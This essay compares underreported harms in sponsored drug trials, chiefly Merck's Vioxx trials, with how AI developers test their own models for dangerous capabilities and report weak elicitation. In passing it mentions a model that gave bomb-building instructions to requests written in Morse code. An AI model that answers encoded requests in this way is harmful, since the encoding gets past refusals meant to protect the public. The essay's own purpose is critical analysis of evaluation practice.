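# Underreported harms in sponsored drug trials as an analogue for dangerous capability tests of AI models

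## Why sponsors hope to find nothing, in drug trials and in tests of AI models

Drug companies test their own products for harm before selling them, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) test their own models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. In both cases the test has a sponsor, the company or body that pays for it and usually runs it. The sponsor gains if the product passes, so it hopes to find nothing. If it finds no harm or no dangerous capability, it reports a negative safety finding. How reliable that finding is depends on how hard the sponsor looked and what happened to the evidence afterwards.

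### What a sponsor does in a drug trial

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to groups, one of which takes the drug while another takes a placebo (an inactive imitation) or an older treatment. The groups should then be alike in everything else, so a difference between them larger than luck would produce suggests that the drug caused it. Before the trial begins, its designers choose a primary outcome, the measure on which they will judge the drug, and they recruit enough people to detect a worthwhile difference in it. They rarely choose a harm as the primary outcome, as Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li point out in *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1* (2021).

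*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the sponsor as the firm that prepares the evidence on a drug and submits it to a regulator, such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The sponsor need not have discovered the drug. It tests the molecule on animals and then on people. Phase I trials check for basic toxicity, and Phase II and III trials examine safety and efficacy in patients. The firm then files a massive dossier, which the regulator uses to decide whether the drug may go on sale. The regulator follows the trials on roughly the same schedule as the firm, but with less precision, and the sponsor can hold parts of the Phase III records that the regulator does not have.

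During a trial, staff record adverse events, which are any unwanted medical occurrences in participants, whether or not the drug caused them. In a trial of paracetamol for back pain, for example, about 20% of the patients on placebo reported an adverse event (Abdel Shaheed, Maher and colleagues, 2022, *Strengthening the reporting of harms of all interventions in clinical trials*). A harm is an unwanted effect that the drug does cause, and researchers infer it by comparing participants who took the drug with those who did not. An adverse event counts as serious if it is fatal, life-threatening or disabling, or if it leads to hospital care; regulators also include birth defects. A severe headache that passes at home is not serious in this sense. In Australia, a doctor who runs a drug trial must tell the sponsor about a serious adverse event within 24 hours of learning of it, which starts the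 process of reporting to the regulator.

A finished trial can produce three documents. The journal article is short, and it is what most doctors read. The registry entry summarizes the results in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov. The clinical study report is the long account that a company submits to regulators. It covers the design, methods, analyses and results, and sometimes includes tables of data for each patient. Few articles or registry entries list every adverse event. Authors apply a rule, such as showing only events above a certain frequency, and the rule can change from one document to the next. Qureshi and colleagues give the example of a single trial of Aristada, an antipsychotic. The drug label, registry entry and journal article each used different thresholds, so the label and the article listed different harms from the same patients.

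### How developers test models for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of AI scientists from 11 countries, lists capabilities to test for, including psychological manipulation, acting autonomously, and knowledge useful in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attacks. Many of these tests are sets of questions that a computer marks. In the model reports that Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines, such question sets made up around 40% of the biological risk tests at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without help from a model, are closer in form to drug trials.

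In elicitation, testers use prompts, tools or further training to try to bring out a model's best performance. They need it because a model may have an ability that ordinary questions do not reveal, and because a model trained to refuse can look like one that is unable to comply. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which came to light only after release. Its contributors judged that the tests of 2025 were "not yet sufficient to rule out" a given harmful capability.

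A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or hold back a model. One example could be the ability to give substantial help to people carrying out cyberattacks. Thresholds do have consequences. Anthropic has activated precautions it calls AI Safety Level 3, a decision Epoch AI considered largely justified on the biological evidence. But the developer commonly writes the threshold, picks the test and interprets the score, whereas a drug company has to persuade an agency that can refuse to approve its drug.

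The model report, often called a system card, is where a developer publishes its test results. It has to serve as both the journal article and the registry entry, and the public rarely gets anything like a clinical study report. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes companies for usually not explaining why results that often look strong should indicate safety. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a reporting standard for such documents. Developers do have one legitimate reason to withhold details, which drug companies lack. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warned that a person with bad intentions could train a model on the questions testers use.

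### The same faults with opposite effects

A sponsor that tests for benefit wants to find a difference between the groups. Most weaknesses in a trial make differences harder to find: too few patients, a short follow-up, patients who stop taking the drug without saying so, vague questions and careless records. The sponsor therefore has a strong reason to correct them. When a sponsor tests for harm, it hopes to find no difference, and the same weaknesses make that result more likely.

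Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack, and a trial gives the drug to 1,000 people and a placebo to another 1,000. With complete records, 40 people in the drug group and 20 in the placebo group have heart attacks. If the drug had no effect on heart attacks, a gap at least that large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred trials. If staff miss half of the events in each group, the counts fall to 20 and 10. The risk still looks doubled, but chance would now produce such a gap more than once in twenty trials, so by the usual convention the researchers would report no significant difference. If the drug prevented heart attacks instead, the same negligence would leave the company without significant evidence that it worked.

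Statisticians know this problem from non-inferiority trials, which aim to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. A careless team can find such a trial easier to pass than a careful team would. Careless trials lack what FDA guidance on trial design calls assay sensitivity, the ability to detect a difference between treatments if there is one. A negative safety finding depends on this ability just as much.

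AI tests are lopsided in the same way. A developer that wants a high coding score will try better prompts, better tools and repeated attempts. But when a low score on a test of skill with pathogens would clear a model for release, the same efforts make clearance less likely. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of the companies' research and incentives, raises the possibility that they will make their evaluations not rigorous enough so that their systems fail less often. Developers do sometimes gain, however, from showing what a model can do.

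Harms can go unreported without fraud. Researchers who had left harms out of their reports told interviewers that the data were uninteresting, that the events were too few, or that journals gave them little space. One said in a 2010 interview with Smyth and colleagues, quoted by Qureshi and colleagues, that the data had shown an increase in harm with the active treatment, but "we ditched it because we weren't expecting it". Harms also go unreported in trials without a commercial sponsor. A 2021 review of 249 trials of exercise for chronic back pain found only 12 that had measured adverse events systematically. Abdel Shaheed and colleagues describe a trial of care for low back pain in which the researchers cited the treatment's low risk as a reason for not collecting such data, although their own chart of participants recorded 20 deaths. The deaths may have had nothing to do with the treatment,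 but the researchers had assumed it was safe and lacked the data to check. A financial interest adds to this existing tendency. Determining whether a company also meant to hide something requires other kinds of evidence, such as the court documents about the painkiller Vioxx.

Sponsors do have reasons to look hard for harms. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a drug company benefits from a good reputation with the regulator because it will need approval for its next products too. Companies also test more than they otherwise would because the regulator usually sets a higher bar than they would set for themselves. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that AI developers don't face this pressure, because rich technology firms can treat fines as a budgeted expense. Even in medicine, the pressure probably gives companies much less reason to look for harms that nobody suspects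 than for harms the regulator is likely to discover anyway.

### The steps from a harm to a reader

Evidence of a harm can be lost at any of eight points between the patient and the person who reads about the trial. Each point has a counterpart in tests of AI models.

| Step | In a drug trial | In an AI capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment | A person whom the drug can hurt joins the trial | Testers get a version of the model that has the ability |
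| Event | The event happens before follow-up ends | The ability shows within the attempts and time allowed |
| Asking | Staff ask about that kind of event | Testers set a task that needs the ability, with good prompts and tools |
| Recording | A doctor writes the event down | The log keeps the answer, and the marker counts it as a success |
| Coding | The standard term keeps the doctor's meaning | The category separates inability from refusal or a broken tool |
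| Analysis | Analysts compare enough people over a long enough time | Analysts compare the score with a threshold set beforehand |
| Publication | The article includes the event | The model report includes the result and the method |
| Reading | Doctors do not take "not significant" for "no harm" | Readers do not take "not shown" for "not able" |

Losses across the steps multiply. If each of eight steps passed on 90% of harms, only about 43% would reach a reader. At 80%, only about 17% would. These figures are invented, but they show how modest losses at each step can hide most harms, even if no one does anything very wrong.

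Patients and doctors describe the same thing in different words, so companies code the reports by translating them into terms from a standard dictionary, usually MedDRA. "Drowsiness", "lethargy" and "sedation", for example, all become "somnolence". Coding can make a signal visible by grouping scattered reports, but if done badly, it can split up reports of the same thing or give a serious event a mild name.

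A patient in a drug trial can have a heart attack whether or not anybody asks about it, while a chatbot displays an ability only after somebody sets it a task. In an AI test, asking about an event and causing it are nearly the same step. Poor elicitation therefore combines the problems of a short trial, in which fewer harms occur, and a vague questionnaire, which picks up fewer of those that do. But many drug trials add up adverse events from the treatment period and from the months after it, when the drug may have left the body, and Abdel Shaheed and colleagues warn that this can exaggerate a drug's harms.

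### Who has compared drugs with AI

Most people who compared drug trials with tests of AI models wanted a similar regulator for AI. In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, proposed an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI" to the US Congress. That December, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* drew lessons from the FDA for overseeing foundation models, the general-purpose systems on which other products are built. Carpenter and Ezell were more doubtful. They defined the FDA's method as compulsory testing combined with a regulator's veto, and argued that it fits AI badly in several ways: the regulated product is hard to define, nobody can list the possible harms with known probabilities, and many actors share the work of building and deploying a model. The AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* reached a similar view of base models but argued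 that the approach could work for particular applications. In December 2024 Microsoft gathered experts from eight fields, including pharmaceuticals, and published their case studies as *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing*.

By 2026 the comparison had entered American politics. In May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the order President Trump signed asked only for voluntary review and allowed 30 days for it, down from 90 in an earlier draft. In July the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used the comparison as a criticism, saying that the government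 might have created an "FDA for AI" in practice, with standards that no one knew. In October the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for FDA-style approval, as Shibu reported in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026).

Fewer writers have compared the tests themselves. In *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a physician with clinical trial experience roughly estimates that safety and quality work accounts for 50–90% of the cost of developing a drug, but a low single-digit percentage of the cost of developing an AI model. The physician also objects that AI developers often rely on teams of three to ten experts, whose failure to elicit a capability doesn't show that other teams would fail too. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adopts a practice from medical journals by asking researchers to declare any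 support from a company whose product they are testing.

Kaur (2026) writes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that early drug approvals treated the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence of safety, until disasters such as thalidomide taught medicine to ask how large a harm a trial could have detected. Kaur applies that question to AI and calculates that a test of ordinary size that finds no harmful outputs is good evidence against common harmful outputs but almost no evidence against rare ones.

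## Evidence from court documents in the Vioxx case

The American company Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from May 1999 until 30 September 2004, when it withdrew the drug because patients taking it had more heart attacks and strokes. By the end of 2005, about 9,200 lawsuits were pending against the company in the United States, according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ. The plaintiffs' lawyers obtained Merck's memos, e-mails, slides and data files by subpoena. Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* puts the total at 20 million pages.

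Documents like these can establish what a company knew and when. A journal article contains the numbers its authors chose to print, but a dated memo can prove that an employee had a different number months earlier. The documents can't show how common such conduct is, because lawyers obtain them only from companies that have been sued, usually over a drug already suspected of causing harm, and then pick from millions of pages the few that help their case.

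The people who know the court documents best often have a stake in the litigation. Krumholz, Ross and colleagues (2007) wrote a critical article in the BMJ, *What have we learnt from Vioxx*, and all four had been consultants to plaintiffs' lawyers. Ted Mayer, a lawyer for Merck, replied that Krumholz and his assistants would receive roughly $300,000 for such work, and that Merck had so far won more than two-thirds of the cases decided by juries. Berman (2021) concluded from internal e-mails that Merck knew of the increased risk while it was promoting the drug. Heinley (2006), writing for the company in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion of improper conduct "simply false". The two sides agree on many of the figures, however, and disagree mainly about what Merck should have done with them.

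### The three missing heart attacks

Older painkillers such as naproxen and ibuprofen block two related enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 relieves pain and inflammation, while blocking COX-1 can damage the stomach. Rofecoxib blocks only COX-2, so Merck expected it to cause fewer ulcers and bleeds. The company ran a large trial, VIGOR (Vioxx Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research), to prove this and get the standard stomach warning removed from the drug's label.

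VIGOR enrolled 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. 4,047 took 50 mg of rofecoxib a day, twice the highest dose then recommended for long-term use, and 4,029 took naproxen. The median patient spent nine months in the trial. Li reported to the FDA's outside advisers, in *Statistical Reviewer Briefing Document for the Advisory Committee*, that 56 patients on rofecoxib had a confirmed ulcer, perforation or bleed, against 121 on naproxen. The trial was a clear success for Merck on the question it was designed to answer.

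Patients on rofecoxib, however, had more heart attacks than patients on naproxen. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the trial in November 2000, in an article that gave only percentages for heart attacks and described the difference as a lower risk with naproxen. The percentages represented 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib and 4 on naproxen. The article left out three more patients on rofecoxib who had heart attacks. *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005), an editorial by three of the journal's editors, gives the figures with and without those three.

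The table gives relative risks, the rate on rofecoxib divided by the rate on naproxen. The brackets show the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference between the drugs. The subgroups separate patients with a medical history that was a reason to take aspirin, such as an earlier stroke or angina, from those without one.

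| Patients | As published | Relative risk | With the three cases | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 v 4 | 4.25 (1.39 to 17.37) | 20 v 4 | 5.00 (1.68 to 20.13) |
| Reason to take aspirin | 8 v 0 | Infinite (at least 1.65) | 8 v 0 | Infinite (at least 1.66) |
| No reason to take aspirin | 9 v 4 | 2.25 (0.63 to 10.02) | 12 v 4 | 3.00 (0.91 to 12.78) |

The three cases went uncounted because the cut-off for heart problems was earlier than the cut-off for stomach problems. Merck's *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2001), a briefing for the same advisers, gives 10 February 2000 as the cut-off for cardiovascular events (those of the heart and blood vessels). The trial ended on 17 March. Reports on 11 more patients arrived after the cut-off, and an independent committee confirmed that five of them had events caused by blood clots.

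Heart attacks in the rofecoxib group occurred at about the same rate before and after the cut-off. The editors estimated that the group had accumulated 2,315 patient-years by the cut-off and 2,698 by the end (a patient-year is one patient followed for one year). There were 17 heart attacks before the cut-off, or 0.73 per 100 patient-years, and three in the few weeks after it, or 0.78 per 100.

The article reported rofecoxib's stomach benefits up to one date but counted heart attacks only up to an earlier one. Using two cut-offs is harder to defend than fixing one in advance, which is normally good practice because it stops researchers from choosing whichever date makes their drug look best.

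The editors had learned of the three cases in 2001, when the FDA published updated data, and had assumed that the authors heard of them too late to include them. A Merck memo dated 5 July 2000 emerged in one of the lawsuits on 21 November 2005. According to Curfman and colleagues, it showed that at least two authors had known about the cases at least two weeks before they submitted the first of two revisions, and four and a half months before publication.

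The editors also found from a computer diskette that someone had deleted cardiovascular data from the manuscript two days before its first submission in May 2000. Accounts differ on what was deleted. KevinMD's *Watergate for Merck* (2005) quotes a Forbes report that early versions contained a blank table headed "CV events" and that the software identified the person who deleted it only as "Merck". Thomas Schnitzer, one of the VIGOR investigators, defended the authors in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006), also saying that the table was empty and so held no data to hide. But in HealthDay's *New England Journal Charges Merck Deleted Vioxx Study Data*, Curfman said the deleted material included the numbers of heart attacks and deaths. By itself, a blank table shows only that the authors had once considered reporting these events separately.

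Merck stood by the article. In a statement reported by MM+M's *NEJM*, the company said that the cut-off was prespecified, that the extra cases "did not materially change" any conclusion, and that it had disclosed them to the FDA in 2000 and presented them publicly in 2001. Schnitzer added that the authors outside Merck had not known of the cases until months after publication. He argued that a fourfold risk and a fivefold risk were essentially the same. James Wright, a Canadian drug researcher whom several law firms had retained as an expert, also criticized the journal's editors, telling CMAJ that they should have reacted in February 2001, when the FDA put the figures online.

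Merck's reply is convincing that it did not hide the late cases from the regulator, since it sent them to the FDA on 13 October 2000. Its defense of the article is weaker. The submission came almost six weeks before the article appeared, and the memo shows that Merck staff had the numbers three months before the submission, so the authors had time to add a sentence about the cases. The lawsuits revealed this timing, but the heart attacks themselves had been public on the FDA's website since early 2001.

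Two of the BMJ authors, Egilman and Presler, made a more serious allegation in their reply to Mayer. They wrote that in December 1999, a week after the trial's safety board told Merck to analyse cardiovascular events, the company removed 21 diagnoses, including heart failure, from the list of those it would send to the independent committee, and backdated the change to October. Both men had worked for plaintiffs, and the charge depends on their reading of the documents. Li's figures give some idea of how much a narrower definition could matter. The committee confirmed clot-related events in 45 patients on rofecoxib and 19 on naproxen, a relative risk of 2.37. When Li counted every cardiovascular event that the trial's doctors had called serious, the totals were 111 and 50, a relative risk of 2.22. The stricter definition therefore barely changed the relative risk but gave totals less than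 half as large.

### The claim that naproxen protected the heart

VIGOR had no placebo group, so the difference in heart attacks could have arisen because rofecoxib caused them or because naproxen prevented them. Both explanations made biological sense. COX-1 helps platelets, the cells that start a clot, stick together, while COX-2 helps the body make prostacyclin, which keeps them apart. Rofecoxib reduces prostacyclin and leaves platelets free to clot, while naproxen also stops platelets from clumping, much as aspirin does. Merck chose the second explanation and supported it with evidence.

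In one of Merck's laboratory studies, naproxen still blocked 93% of platelet clumping just before the next dose was due. Low-dose aspirin blocked 92% in another study, and ibuprofen's effect faded between doses. VIGOR patients on naproxen also had 3.5 times as many nosebleeds as those on rofecoxib, which fits a drug that thins the blood. Merck then compared VIGOR with its osteoarthritis trials, in which doctors reported serious clot-related events at a rate of 2.05 per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 2.27 on painkillers other than naproxen. The rate in VIGOR was similar on rofecoxib, at 2.37, but only 1.19 on naproxen, so the naproxen group looked unusual. But Merck acknowledged in the same briefing that the VIGOR results "taken by themselves" could not distinguish between the two explanations.

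The main difficulty with Merck's explanation was the size of the effect it required. If rofecoxib did nothing to the heart, a relative risk of 5 means that naproxen prevented four out of five heart attacks. Merck cited a related drug, flurbiprofen, that had cut repeat heart attacks by 70% over six months, but no trial had tested naproxen itself for this purpose. *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) reports that observational studies later suggested only a mild protective effect. The trial had so few heart attacks that its estimate was imprecise, so a smaller effect might have been enough to explain the result. The lower end of the confidence interval was 1.68 with the three missing cases included, which corresponds to a 40% reduction by naproxen, and 1.39 without them, which corresponds to 28%. The omission therefore made Merck's explanation look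 a little easier to believe.

The comparison with earlier trials was also imperfect. Patients in the osteoarthritis trials averaged about 25 mg of rofecoxib a day, half the VIGOR dose. If the harm rose with the dose, those trials could look reassuring even if the VIGOR dose was dangerous. Merck replied that event rates were nearly identical at the two doses, but the patients differed in age, sex and disease, so this was weak evidence too.

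VIGOR had no placebo group, so *Risk of Cardiovascular Events Associated With Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* (Mukherjee, Nissen and Topol, August 2001) compared its rofecoxib group with 23,407 people on placebo in four older trials of aspirin. The heart attack rate was 0.74% a year on rofecoxib and 0.52% on placebo. The rate in VIGOR's naproxen group was about 0.15%, less than a third of the placebo rate. These figures are weak evidence that naproxen protected the heart and that rofecoxib also harmed it. Only four people on naproxen had heart attacks, so luck may explain part of the low rate, and Mukherjee and colleagues warned that rheumatoid arthritis, which VIGOR's patients had, raises the risk of a heart attack.

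Some of VIGOR's other results were harder to attribute to naproxen. Li reported that 28 patients on rofecoxib left the trial because of high blood pressure, compared with 6 on naproxen, and that 19 patients on rofecoxib had heart failure, compared with 9 on naproxen. An effect on platelets doesn't readily explain either difference. In total, 378 patients on rofecoxib had a serious adverse event, compared with 315 on naproxen. Rofecoxib therefore had the worse overall record at this dose, even though the totals include stomach bleeds, which it reduced.

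The naproxen explanation obscured the harm more than the omission of three heart attacks did. With 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib against 4 on naproxen, chance alone would produce such an uneven split in only about 7 trials in 1,000. With 20 against 4, the figure falls below 2 in 1,000. Doctors would have had good reason to worry if either result had been described to them as a fourfold or fivefold increase on rofecoxib. If they read instead that naproxen lowered the risk, they could conclude that rofecoxib was harmless and that patients might simply need aspirin as well.

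The omission did matter for one of the article's claims. The article had distinguished between patients who should have been taking aspirin and everyone else, which implied, as Curfman told HealthDay, that "only people at high risk were at risk". All three missing patients belonged to the supposedly safe group. The claim was poorly supported even without them, since 9 heart attacks against 4 are compatible with anything from no effect to a tenfold increase. Adding the three patients makes it 12 against 4, and the confidence interval still just includes 1.

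More broadly, the editors told Pharmaceutical Executive that the article should have given stomach and cardiovascular events roughly equal space, with tables for both. That would probably have helped readers more than the three extra cases, because it would have let them judge the naproxen explanation for themselves.

### Deaths in the Alzheimer trials

Merck's best evidence against a direct harm came from two trials that compared 25 mg of rofecoxib with a placebo, so naproxen could not affect the comparison. Trial 078 tested whether the drug could prevent Alzheimer's disease in 1,457 people with mild cognitive impairment. Trial 091 tested it as a treatment in 692 people with probable or possible Alzheimer's. Merck looked at the unfinished trials in September 2000 and found that 32 people on rofecoxib had suffered serious clot-related events, compared with 40 on placebo. The company presented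 these figures to the FDA's advisers in February 2001.

Two months later, on 8 April 2001, a Merck statistician reported 34 deaths on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo in an internal memo. The hazard ratio, which compares death rates over time and can be read like a relative risk, was 2.99 (confidence interval 1.55 to 5.77). In July, Merck sent the FDA a safety report on the same two trials. The company reported 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo, and concluded that the deaths did not point to a specific increased risk. *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease* (Psaty and Kronmal, 2008) compares the two sets of figures.

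Both sets add up to 46 deaths, but the company counted them by different rules. The April memo was an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts events in everyone who joined the trial, including events after they stop taking the drug. An on-treatment analysis counts only events during treatment or shortly afterwards. The July report used a different rule for each trial.

| Trial | April 2001, intention-to-treat | July 2001, sent to the FDA | Deaths counted in July |
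|---|---|---|---|
| 091 | 13 v 3 | 14 v 8 | During the 12-month study and for three months after it |
| 078 | 21 v 9 | 15 v 9 | During treatment and for 14 days after it |
| Both | 34 v 12 | 29 v 17 | A mixture of the two |

In trial 091, the July report covered a longer period than the April memo, which added one death on rofecoxib and five on placebo. In trial 078, it covered a shorter period for people who had stopped treatment, which removed six deaths on rofecoxib and none on placebo. Both changes narrowed the gap. Together, they meant that the proportion who died on rofecoxib fell from about 2.9 to 1.7 times the proportion on placebo. The memo's figures gave 34 deaths on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo across the two trials, and a split that uneven would occur by chance roughly 2 times in 1,000. The report's figures gave 29 and 17, and a split that uneven would occur by chance about 1 time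 in 10, so the increase in deaths was no longer statistically significant by the usual convention.

Psaty and Kronmal blame this mainly on the on-treatment method, but their own figures suggest that the mixture of rules mattered more. Merck's researchers later published an article on trial 091 that lists 9 deaths on rofecoxib and 2 on placebo during treatment or within 14 days of the last dose. Trial 078 had 15 and 9, so a single on-treatment rule gives 24 deaths on rofecoxib and 11 on placebo across the two trials. That is still more than double the risk, and chance would produce such a split in about 4 trials in 100. The result was similar in Merck's internal slides from November 2001, which also included a third, smaller Alzheimer trial. They put the relative risk of death at 2.43 on treatment and 2.56 by intention-to-treat, both significant.

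Both on-treatment and intention-to-treat analyses can mislead. If a patient stops taking a drug because of chest pain and dies of a heart attack three weeks later, an on-treatment analysis with a 14-day limit leaves that death out, even though the drug may have caused it. But if another patient dies of something unrelated two years after stopping, an intention-to-treat analysis counts the death, which makes the drug's effect harder to detect. Psaty and Kronmal recommend always running an intention-to-treat analysis, whatever other analyses researchers run. Their case was particularly strong here because the plan for these trials, unlike that for many other Merck trials, specified intention-to-treat for safety.

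The drug may not have caused every extra death. By the end of trial 078, 12 people had died more than 48 weeks after they stopped treatment, and 11 of them had been on rofecoxib. A painkiller seems unlikely to kill people a year after they last took it, so chance may have contributed. The September 2000 figures had also shown slightly fewer heart attacks on rofecoxib, 9 against 12. Merck could reasonably have been unsure how to interpret the deaths, but that was a reason to show the FDA the April analysis and let it judge.

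In December 2001 the FDA nevertheless pointed out the excess deaths in trial 091 and asked whether the safety monitoring board for trial 078 knew about them. Such a board is an independent group that reviews a trial's results as they come in and can recommend stopping the trial. Merck replied that trial 078 had no board. It had not told the ethics committees at the trial sites about the deaths either, because it did not believe there was a safety issue, and it described the differences as "most consistent with chance fluctuations".

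Trial 078 continued for about two more years, during which another 20 people on rofecoxib and 12 on placebo died. Merck sent the FDA its intention-to-treat figures in 2003, without detailed analysis or comment. The articles on the two trials, published in 2004 and 2005, listed deaths in the text but included no statistical tests, and both called rofecoxib well tolerated.

Kronmal had worked for plaintiffs' lawyers as a paid expert from 2005 to 2007 and was still involved in some cases when the study appeared. Psaty had not taken part in the litigation. They used only public documents and posted them online. The lawyers' only role in the paper was to check that the documents were public. Kronmal's conflict of interest matters less for the central comparison, because a Merck statistician produced the counts of 34 and 12 deaths and Merck sent the counts of 29 and 17 to the FDA. Kronmal's own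 analysis of the company's final data found 57 deaths against 29, with most of the excess from causes other than cancer. That analysis deserves more caution, as does Psaty and Kronmal's opinion that a safety board would have stopped the trial early.

These trials show better than VIGOR what court documents can add. The VIGOR heart attacks became public within three months of the article, but without the lawsuits, outsiders might never have learned that Merck had calculated a threefold increase in deaths in these trials before it sent the FDA a lower figure.

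### APPROVe and the withdrawal

Sales of Vioxx continued during the argument about naproxen. In September 2001 the FDA sent Merck a warning letter over its promotion of the drug, according to the trade publication Pink Sheet. The VIGOR results were added to the drug's label in April 2002, 22 months after the FDA received them, according to a Senate Finance Committee timeline. Karha and Topol criticized Merck for not running a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart. The company had planned a study of cardiovascular outcomes in 2002, according to its *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005), but the answer about heart risk came first from a trial with a different purpose.

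That trial was APPROVe (Adenomatous Polyp Prevention on Vioxx), which tested whether rofecoxib could prevent new growths in the bowel. About 2,600 people who had already had such growths took either 25 mg of rofecoxib or a placebo daily, for a planned three years. The researchers excluded anyone with a history of cardiovascular disease. Even so, 3.5% of the rofecoxib group had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 1.9% of the placebo group, a gap that chance alone would produce in fewer than 1 trial in 1,000. The difference appeared after 18 months of treatment, twice the median time patients spent in VIGOR.

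Nobody in APPROVe was assigned naproxen, so its supposed protective effect could not explain the result. Naproxen may still have contributed to the gap in VIGOR, but it could no longer account for all of the gap. A 2005 FDA review found that other COX-2 drugs also increased cardiovascular risk compared with placebo, which made a direct effect of rofecoxib even more plausible.

The difference in APPROVe was 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 people. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* multiplies that rate by the 80 million people who took the drug worldwide to estimate a possible 1.3 million additional events. This is probably too high because it assumes that the average user took rofecoxib for as long as the people in the trial, but doctors also prescribed it for short-term pain. Karha and Topol thought tens of thousands of additional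 events were very likely.

Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide on 30 September 2004. In January 2005, it told the FDA's advisers that the cardiovascular events had been infrequent and that it did not know how the drug caused them, but that patients had other treatments available.

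## How trial design lowers the number of harms seen

Merck won approval for Vioxx in 1999 with trials that lasted three to six months and enrolled people at low risk of heart disease, according to Karha and Topol. Even if the company had published every event in those trials, doctors would have seen few heart attacks. The people who design a trial choose who takes the drug, how much they take, for how long, and what the comparison group takes. Each choice can reduce the number of harms that occur or the difference in harms between the groups. The designers usually have a reason unrelated to hiding harm, and often a good one.

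### Excluding people at high risk

Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a heart attack. Each year, it causes 2 extra heart attacks per 1,000 people in a group that would otherwise have 2, and 20 extra in a group that would otherwise have 20. Researchers who enrol only the lower-risk group may get the relative risk right, but they will find a tenth as many extra heart attacks as the drug would cause in the higher-risk group.

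The TARGET trial of lumiracoxib, another COX-2 painkiller, had 18,325 participants, more than twice as many as VIGOR, but excluded anyone with an earlier heart attack or stroke. Cardiovascular events were slightly more frequent on lumiracoxib than on older painkillers (hazard ratio 1.14), but the difference was not statistically significant. Karha and Topol thought even this trial lacked the statistical power to detect a difference in heart attacks, because its participants were at such low risk.

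Doctors have an ethical reason for such exclusions, since few would give a drug suspected of causing heart attacks to someone who has just had one. Very ill people also have many medical events unrelated to the drug, which can make its effects harder to detect. With these patients excluded, the results apply to people like the participants. Karha and Topol wanted safety trials to include heart patients who were already taking proven treatments such as aspirin, which would partly protect them.

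Antidepressant trials have the same problem. Antonuccio and Healy (2012) point out in *Relabeling the Medications We Call Antidepressants* that these trials have typically excluded suicidal patients. Brent, Gibbons and colleagues (2018), who agree with them on little else, add in *Antidepressants in paediatric depression* that a recent suicide attempt rules a young person out of almost all drug trials for childhood depression. In 24 trials with 4,400 young people, the FDA found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those on an antidepressant and 2% of those on placebo. Nobody in those trials died by suicide. Antonuccio and Healy, critics of the drugs, conclude that the exclusions limit what anyone knows about the risk.

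Brent and colleagues think others have exaggerated the risk. (Gibbons has been an expert witness for the drug companies Pfizer, Wyeth and GSK.) They cite a study of a large healthcare system in which a suicide attempt was a common reason for starting an antidepressant, and attempts were most frequent before treatment began. They take this as a sign that the drugs protect people. The evidence is weak, because if an attempt brings a patient to the doctor, attempts will peak before treatment whether or not it works. Antidepressants could be more dangerous for suicidal patients than the trials suggest, or they could help. The exclusions protected participants but left doctors without randomised evidence on some of the patients they most often treat.

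### Removing people who react to the drug

A run-in is a period before randomisation in which all participants take the same treatment. In an active run-in they take the drug under test, and those who react badly leave before the researchers assign the rest to groups.

If 40 of 1,000 eligible patients would react to a drug, and 30 of them react during an active run-in and leave, 10 of the remaining 970 would react to the drug. It would then appear to cause the reaction in about 1% of people instead of 4%. If half the remaining patients take a placebo, the researchers will see about 5 reactions in the drug group, compared with 20 if they had randomised everyone at the start. With no reactions on placebo, a split of 5 to 0 would occur by chance about once in 16 trials, which is too often to be significant by the usual convention, while a split of 20 to 0 would almost never occur by chance.

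Trials for heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, have often used active run-ins. Carvedilol, a beta-blocker, improves survival but can make the condition worse at first. *Run-in Periods in Randomized Trials* (Pablos-Méndez, Barr and Shea, 1998) examines two sets of carvedilol trials, one in the United States and one in Australia and New Zealand. *Angiotensin–Neprilysin Inhibition versus Enalapril in Heart Failure* (McMurray, Packer and colleagues, 2014) reports the results of PARADIGM-HF, a much larger Novartis-funded trial that compared the company's drug LCZ696 (sacubitril-valsartan) with an older drug, enalapril.

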